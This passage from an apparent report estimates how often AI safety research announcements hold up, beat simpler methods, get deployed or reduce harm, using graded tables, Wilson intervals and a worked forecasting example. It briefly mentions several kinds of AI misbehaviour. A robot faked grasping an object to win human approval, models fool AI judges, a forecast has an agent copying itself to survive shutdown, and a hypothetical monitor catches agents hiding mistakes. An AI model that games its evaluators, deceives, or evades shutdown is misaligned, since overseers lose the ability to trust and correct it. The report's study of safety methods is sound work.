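Politicians also fail when they promise results they can't control. In 2010 the British Conservatives promised to cut net migration below 100,000 a year. They took office and missed the target, partly because citizens of other EU countries had a legal right to move to Britain.

Part of the gap comes from differences in grading. Thomson and colleagues gave credit for partial fulfilment and excluded vague pledges. If a medical promise counted as partly fulfilled once its treatment reached a randomised trial, the rate in the 2003 study would be 27% instead of 5%, which is still less than half the rate for governing parties.

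### Which record fits a safety promise

A safety promise usually depends on both a discovery and an action. A lab can't make sparse autoencoders reveal flaws that other methods miss by trying harder to keep its word, but it can decide whether to include them in its release tests. The record for election pledges is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a lab will adopt a method, at least when the lab has said that it will use the method itself. Medicine is a better guide to whether the method will beat simpler ones or reduce harm. Anthropic's dated goals fit this division fairly well, since the company wrote its report on data retention on time but only partly met its alignment goal.

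Adoption is also easier in AI than in medicine. A drug company generally needs favourable trials before it can sell a new drug, while a lab can add a new check to its release process whenever it likes. Most labs in the sample also own the models they would use their research on. In the 2003 medical study, human testing came about eight times faster when one of a paper's authors worked in industry. So the 5% licensing rate probably underestimates how often labs adopt their own methods. But a mention in a system card is much weaker evidence that a method works than a licence is that a treatment works.

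A starting estimate of 1% to 5% seems fair for the chance that a promised method will reduce harm in ordinary use within twenty years. Judging by results in medicine, the chance that it will beat an alternative in at least one good test may be about one in five. Direct evidence about the method should change both estimates substantially.

These comparisons with other fields are tentative, partly because nobody has been able to follow most safety promises for long. Nearly all the promises about language models in the sample date from 2022 or later. Among the therapies that Ineichen and colleagues traced, those that reached people took a median of five years from the first animal study, and those that won approval took ten. Someone who had graded them after three years would have missed most of the eventual successes. AI researchers can test a tool in weeks, so three years of their work may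 be equivalent to many more in medicine, but no one knows how many. In medicine, technologies without a published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom got one later, which gives a rough point at which to give up on them, but safety research is too young to have a similar cutoff.

The other reason is that AI models change much faster than patients do. A treatment that worked on people in 1983 will generally work on people in 2002, but a safety method has to work on models that did not exist when its inventors announced it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, becomes less useful as models learn to reason without writing. Change can also make a method more useful, if a more capable AI investigator makes better use of a tool that earlier investigators misread. Adversarial training may be most comparable to an antibiotic, which can pass every trial and still lose its effect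 as bacteria adapt.

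## The base rates that emerge

Medicine and politics give only a rough starting point for judging safety promises. A direct count would be better, but no one appears to have published a count of how often the promises in AI safety announcements come true. The closest substitutes are scorecards of companies' conduct and graded lists of forecasts about AI in general. The count below is therefore this report's own. A single grader assigned the verdicts already knowing the outcomes, which falls short of the procedure recommended earlier, and others may reasonably grade some differently.

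### Grading the eighteen announcements

The count covers the whole sample, including the six announcements on scalable oversight, whose promises were as open-ended as the others. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method as one step towards safe AI, because people would no longer have to write out a goal and risk getting it slightly wrong. In OpenAI's announcement on debate, Irving and colleagues wrote that they believed the method could eventually help train systems for tasks beyond human ability. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) aims to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) presents a way to start work now on aligning superhuman models. The easiest statement to check is in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which says the company was "beginning the work" of giving models like CriticGPT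 to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. These four OpenAI announcements gave no date or probability for the benefits.

Because the labs set no deadlines, the count covers outcomes up to 5 December 2026, and an announcement is considered ready to judge after two years. For the two announcements from 2025, any answer that is not already yes is recorded as "too early".

A result held up if another team or later work confirmed it or successfully built on it. It partly held up if later evidence was mixed, or if no replication turned up. A method beat simpler ones if it did better in a fair comparison on a safety task and no comparable test showed the opposite. For a training method, the comparison can be with the same model without the training. "Untested" means no comparison turned up.

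When several announcements describe the same method and a lab used it, only that lab's latest announcement of the method gets strict credit, so that one audit isn't counted twice.

The first six rows are on interpretability, the next six on adversarial training and the last six on scalable oversight.

| Announcement | Did the result hold up? | Did it beat simpler methods on a safety task? | Was it used on a deployed system? | Is there evidence of reduced harm? |
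|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation atlases, 2019 | Partly: no outside repeat found | No: untested | No: no use reported | No: not in use |
| Explaining neurons, 2023 | Yes: Anthropic made a similar procedure work | No: untested | No: no use reported | No: not in use |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | Yes: large models have features too | No: linear probes detected harm better | Partly: an audit used a scaled-up version | No: the audit only measured behaviour |
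| *Mapping the Mind*, 2024 | Yes: OpenAI found features in GPT-4 | No: a simple steering vector did as well | Yes: audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No: the audit only measured behaviour |
| GPT-4 features, 2024 | Yes: Anthropic had a similar result | No: untested | No: planned test never reported | No: not in use |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Yes: the technique worked in other labs | No: a linear probe won on Gemma 2 | No: a research tool | No: not in use |
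| Kohli and colleagues, 2019 | Yes: automated attacks later exposed flaws in products | Yes: minutes, against days of random testing | No: no use reported | No: not in use |
| Unforeseen attacks, 2019 | Yes: later studies agreed | Partly: exposes weaknesses but is not a defence | No: GPT-5.5's tests used known attacks | No: not in use |
| Injury filter, 2022 | Partly: Redwood corrected its account | Partly: harder to fool, perhaps only by familiar attacks | No: a research filter | No: not in use |
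| Instruction hierarchy, 2024 | Yes: OpenAI built on it in 2026 | Yes: beat the same model without it | Yes: in ChatGPT's models | No: no figures on users |
| Gemini safeguards, 2025 | Too early | Too early | Yes: in Gemini when announced | Too early |
| ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 | Too early | Too early | Yes: in Atlas when announced | Too early |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Yes: now standard for chatbots | Partly: nicer backflip than a hand-written goal gave | Yes: ChatGPT and others | No: no figures on users |
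| Debate, 2018 | Partly: depends on what the judge can see | Partly: beat consultancy, but often not the unaided judge | No: no use reported | No: not in use |
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | Partly: no outside repeat found | No: untested | No: no use reported | No: not in use |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Yes: Anthropic still relies on it | Partly: saves human labels, but models can fool AI judges | Yes: in Claude | No: no figures on users |
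| Weak-to-strong generalization, 2023 | Partly: failed on some altered data | No: did poorly on chatbot preferences | No: no use reported | No: not in use |
| CriticGPT, 2024 | Yes: critiques helped on other tasks too | Yes: assisted reviewers did better | Partly: OpenAI said it was starting | No: no figures on users |

Some of these verdicts rest on thin evidence. OpenAI's work on explaining neurons counts as having held up because Anthropic later used a similar procedure to describe and score features. That shows the procedure works elsewhere, but most of OpenAI's own explanations had scored poorly.

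CriticGPT is marked "yes" for beating simpler methods because reviewers using it did better than reviewers working alone about 60% of the time. A second figure, 63%, is described differently in two sources. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. In OpenAI's announcement, 63% is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

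The backflip comparison is weaker still. OpenAI spent two hours writing a goal by hand for a simulated robot and judged the resulting flip less elegant than the one learned from about 900 human choices. The same announcement describes a robot that learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object. OpenAI therefore knew of one way preference training could go wrong eight years before the sycophantic ChatGPT update.

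### Rates and intervals

Eighteen announcements are a small sample, so each rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval suits small counts. If a share p̂ of n announcements got a yes, it runs between the two values of

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Labs used six of the eighteen methods on a deployed system, so p̂ is 0.333 and n is 18. The part before the ± is 0.333 + 0.107 = 0.440, and the part after it is 0.243. Dividing both by 1.213 gives 0.363 ± 0.200, or about 16% to 56%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give an interval of zero width for a count of 0 out of 18, as if failure were certain. Wilson's gives 0% to 18%.

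| Outcome | Yes, strict credit | 95% interval | Yes, lenient credit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result held up | 11 of 18 (61%) | 39–80% | 11 of 18 (61%) | 39–80% |
| Beat simpler methods | 3 of 18 (17%) | 6–39% | 5 of 18 (28%) | 12–51% |
| Used on a deployed system | 6 of 18 (33%) | 16–56% | 7 of 18 (39%) | 20–61% |
| Evidence of reduced harm | 0 of 18 (0%) | 0–18% | 0 of 18 (0%) | 0–18% |

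Lenient credit changes three answers to yes. *Towards Monosemanticity* gets credit for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic described its later work on large models as a scaled-up version of the same technique. Debate gets credit for AI critiques, because OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) traces this research back to debate. The paper reports that people who saw critiques of model-written summaries found 50% more flaws, and that the share who spotted the planted flaw in deliberately misleading summaries rose from 27% to 45%. Weak-to-strong generalization gets credit for the automated researchers that recovered 97% of the performance gap on chat data.

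Natural language autoencoders, the most successful interpretability tool in the search for a hidden objective, came too late for the sample. Their developers used earlier work on features to choose which layer to read. That might justify a rating of "partly" for Anthropic's two announcements on features on beating simpler methods, but nothing higher.

The rates differ between research areas. Figures for lenient credit are in brackets where they differ.

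| Research area | Held up | Beat simpler methods | Used on a deployed system | Reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 1 of 6, 17% (2 of 6, 33%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Adversarial training | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Scalable oversight | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 6, 17% (3 of 6, 50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

These figures are too imprecise to rank the areas. The Wilson interval for 3 of 6 runs from 19% to 81%, and even 0 of 6 is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The pattern in interpretability is still suggestive. Its findings held up more often than those of the other areas, but none of the six methods clearly beat a simpler one, so the work was less useful than researchers had hoped.

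Labs adopted methods more often than those methods beat simpler ones, which fits the earlier comparison with politics and medicine. Only the instruction hierarchy held up, beat a simpler alternative, and went into a product. OpenAI reported a finding on its page about the method and made no prediction, so no method announced with a forecast has yet done all three.

### How much the rates depend on the grading

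Leaving out the two 2025 announcements is arguably correct, because they could be scored as a yes but not as a no. Another choice is to count each "partly" as half a yes.

| Outcome | Strict count | Without the two from 2025 | "Partly" as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result held up | 61% | 69% | 75% |
| Beat simpler methods | 17% | 19% | 31% |
| Used on a deployed system | 33% | 25% | 39% |
| Evidence of reduced harm | 0% | 0% | 0% |

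The rate for beating simpler methods rises from 17% to 31% if the five announcements with mixed results get half credit. People who quote different rates may therefore still agree about the result of every experiment.

The verdict on debate is the most open to dispute. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, which was a safety task, debate training kept a model from learning to fool its judge, while ordinary AI feedback did not. The table lists debate as "partly" because earlier trials gave mixed results. A grader who cared mainly about training would change that to "yes," which would raise the overall rate from 17% to 22% and the rate for scalable oversight from 17% to 33%.

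The instruction hierarchy also may not belong in a count of promises. Without it, the rates fall to 12% for beating simpler methods and 29% for use on a deployed system.

The intervals treat the announcements as independent, but four of them are about sparse autoencoders and have largely linked outcomes. Merging those four into one leaves fifteen announcements, of which 20% beat simpler methods and 40% went into use. None of these changes moves a rate outside its original interval. The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, which account for chance but not for a grader's judgement.

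### Biases in the sample

Famous announcements are over-represented in the sample, and methods often become famous because they worked. Preference training is included partly because ChatGPT made it important. If there were one forgotten announcement for every one in the sample, and none of the forgotten methods beat a simpler one, the rate for beating simpler methods would fall from 3 of 18 to 3 of 36, or 8%. Nobody knows how many forgotten announcements there are, so the 8% only illustrates how large the bias could be and is not a corrected rate.

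Researchers also seldom publish failures, though Redwood's correction and Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders are exceptions. A team that fails to repeat a result may move on without publishing the failure, which makes results look more reliable than they are. The table counts unreported use as no use, which makes use look less common than it is. OpenAI planned to test its features on its most advanced models and may have done so without telling anyone. The 0% for reduced harm is probably also too low, because almost nobody has tried to measure harm.

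Vague promises, such as Google DeepMind's for Gemma Scope, are easier to call kept. Asking the same four questions about every announcement removes much of this advantage, but the answers no longer measure each promise by its own wording. A team that hoped only to help other researchers gets the same "no" on whether its work reduced harm as a team that promised to protect users.

### Graded records about AI

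The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% (Wilson interval 36% to 59%), or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The record is good evidence of how forecasts turn out when forecasters commit to them, because they fix the wording in advance and publish a reason for every verdict. But they choose the questions and grade themselves, and the results vary a lot from year to year. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were hits, and five were partly right.

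Many of the forecasters' misses were early rather than wrong. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They graded this a miss a year later, but it then came true. Most safety promises have no deadline, so nobody can judge whether they were merely early.

The State of AI Report's predictions also differ from research promises because they concern events in the world, such as a benchmark score, a law or a company sale. Even the safety predictions take this form. One on its public scorecard for 2027 is that a deployed agent will copy itself elsewhere and keep running after someone shuts down the original. An outsider can see whether that happened, but it would be much harder to establish whether a safety method prevented it. Only three of the predictions graded through 2025 were about safety, and two of them came true.

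People may be better at forecasting measured scores than wider effects. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The median forecast for the best score on a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. For the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, the median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

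In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

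Two of the researchers independently graded each of the 480 answers and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussion. If each grader marked yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51. Graders can therefore disagree often even on simple questions with a written standard, and the eighteen verdicts above had no second grader.

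The scores also depend on small choices. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three requirements, so the average can't have exceeded 20.8%, and 17% must be the more accurate figure.

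Their 53% is not a base rate for research promises, because most of the commitments are about things a company can simply do. For example, one of the 30 questions is whether the company advances AI safety research. A company can satisfy that by publishing a paper, regardless of what later happens to the method in it. The score also depends on disclosure, since a company got a zero for any commitment it kept privately. The count of announcements depends on disclosure too, and the researchers' main recommendation applies to both. They recommend that whoever makes a commitment specify what evidence would show that they had kept it.

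### Setting probabilities for a new announcement

Suppose a lab announces a monitor in December 2026 that reads a coding agent's activations and warns when the agent is about to hide a mistake. The lab writes, "we hope this will help us catch deception that agents do not put into words." It has released the code and plans to use the monitor when testing its next model. In the lab's own blind test, the monitor beat a linear probe and a second model that read the agent's written work.

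A reader wants to set a probability for each outcome by December 2029. Three years is a reasonable period because half the announcements in the sample are more than about three years old. Before choosing the probabilities, the reader writes down what will count as each outcome happening.

In the sample, 61% of results held up. Open code makes it more likely that someone will repeat the experiment, but it also makes a failure more likely to come to light. The reader therefore keeps the estimate that the result will hold up at 60%.

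**Will it beat simpler methods?** In the sample, three announced methods beat simpler ones and fifteen either did not or have not yet, so the starting odds are 3 to 15, or 0.2. This lab has already reported a win over two sensible alternatives. The reader guesses that such a report is three times as likely for a method that will pass later tests as for one that won't, which raises the odds to 0.6 and the probability to 0.6/1.6, or about 38%. The factor of three is a judgement, and a factor of two would give 29%. The reader settles on 30% because none of the six interpretability methods in the sample has beaten simpler methods, and planted deception is probably easier to detect than the natural kind.

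**Will the lab use it on a deployed system?** The starting rate is 33%, but the reader raises it to 65% because the lab controls its own release tests and has said what it will do. Governing parties at least partly fulfil 59% of their pledges, and a lab has the advantage of not needing a coalition partner. The estimate should be lower if the method is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) announced a method for tracing circuits, and at that time a person needed several hours to understand what it revealed about a prompt of a few dozen words.

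**Will there be evidence that it reduced harm?** None of the eighteen has evidence of reduced harm, but an estimate of 0% would be too confident. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 20, or 5%. Three years is a short time to collect such evidence, and the lab hasn't said it will try, so the reader lowers this to 3%. The estimate must not be higher than the 65% for use, because a monitor can't reduce harm in a product that doesn't have it.

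By December 2029, suppose a second team has confirmed the result and the lab has used the monitor on a released model. In an outside test it did no better than a linear probe, and nobody has measured its effect on harm. The reader's Brier score is

((0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² + (0.65 − 1)² + (0.03 − 0)²) / 4 ≈ 0.093

If the monitor had beaten the probe, the reader would have scored 0.193, only a little better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Four answers about one announcement are too few to tell skill from luck, so the reader would have to do this for several dozen announcements before trusting the adjustments.
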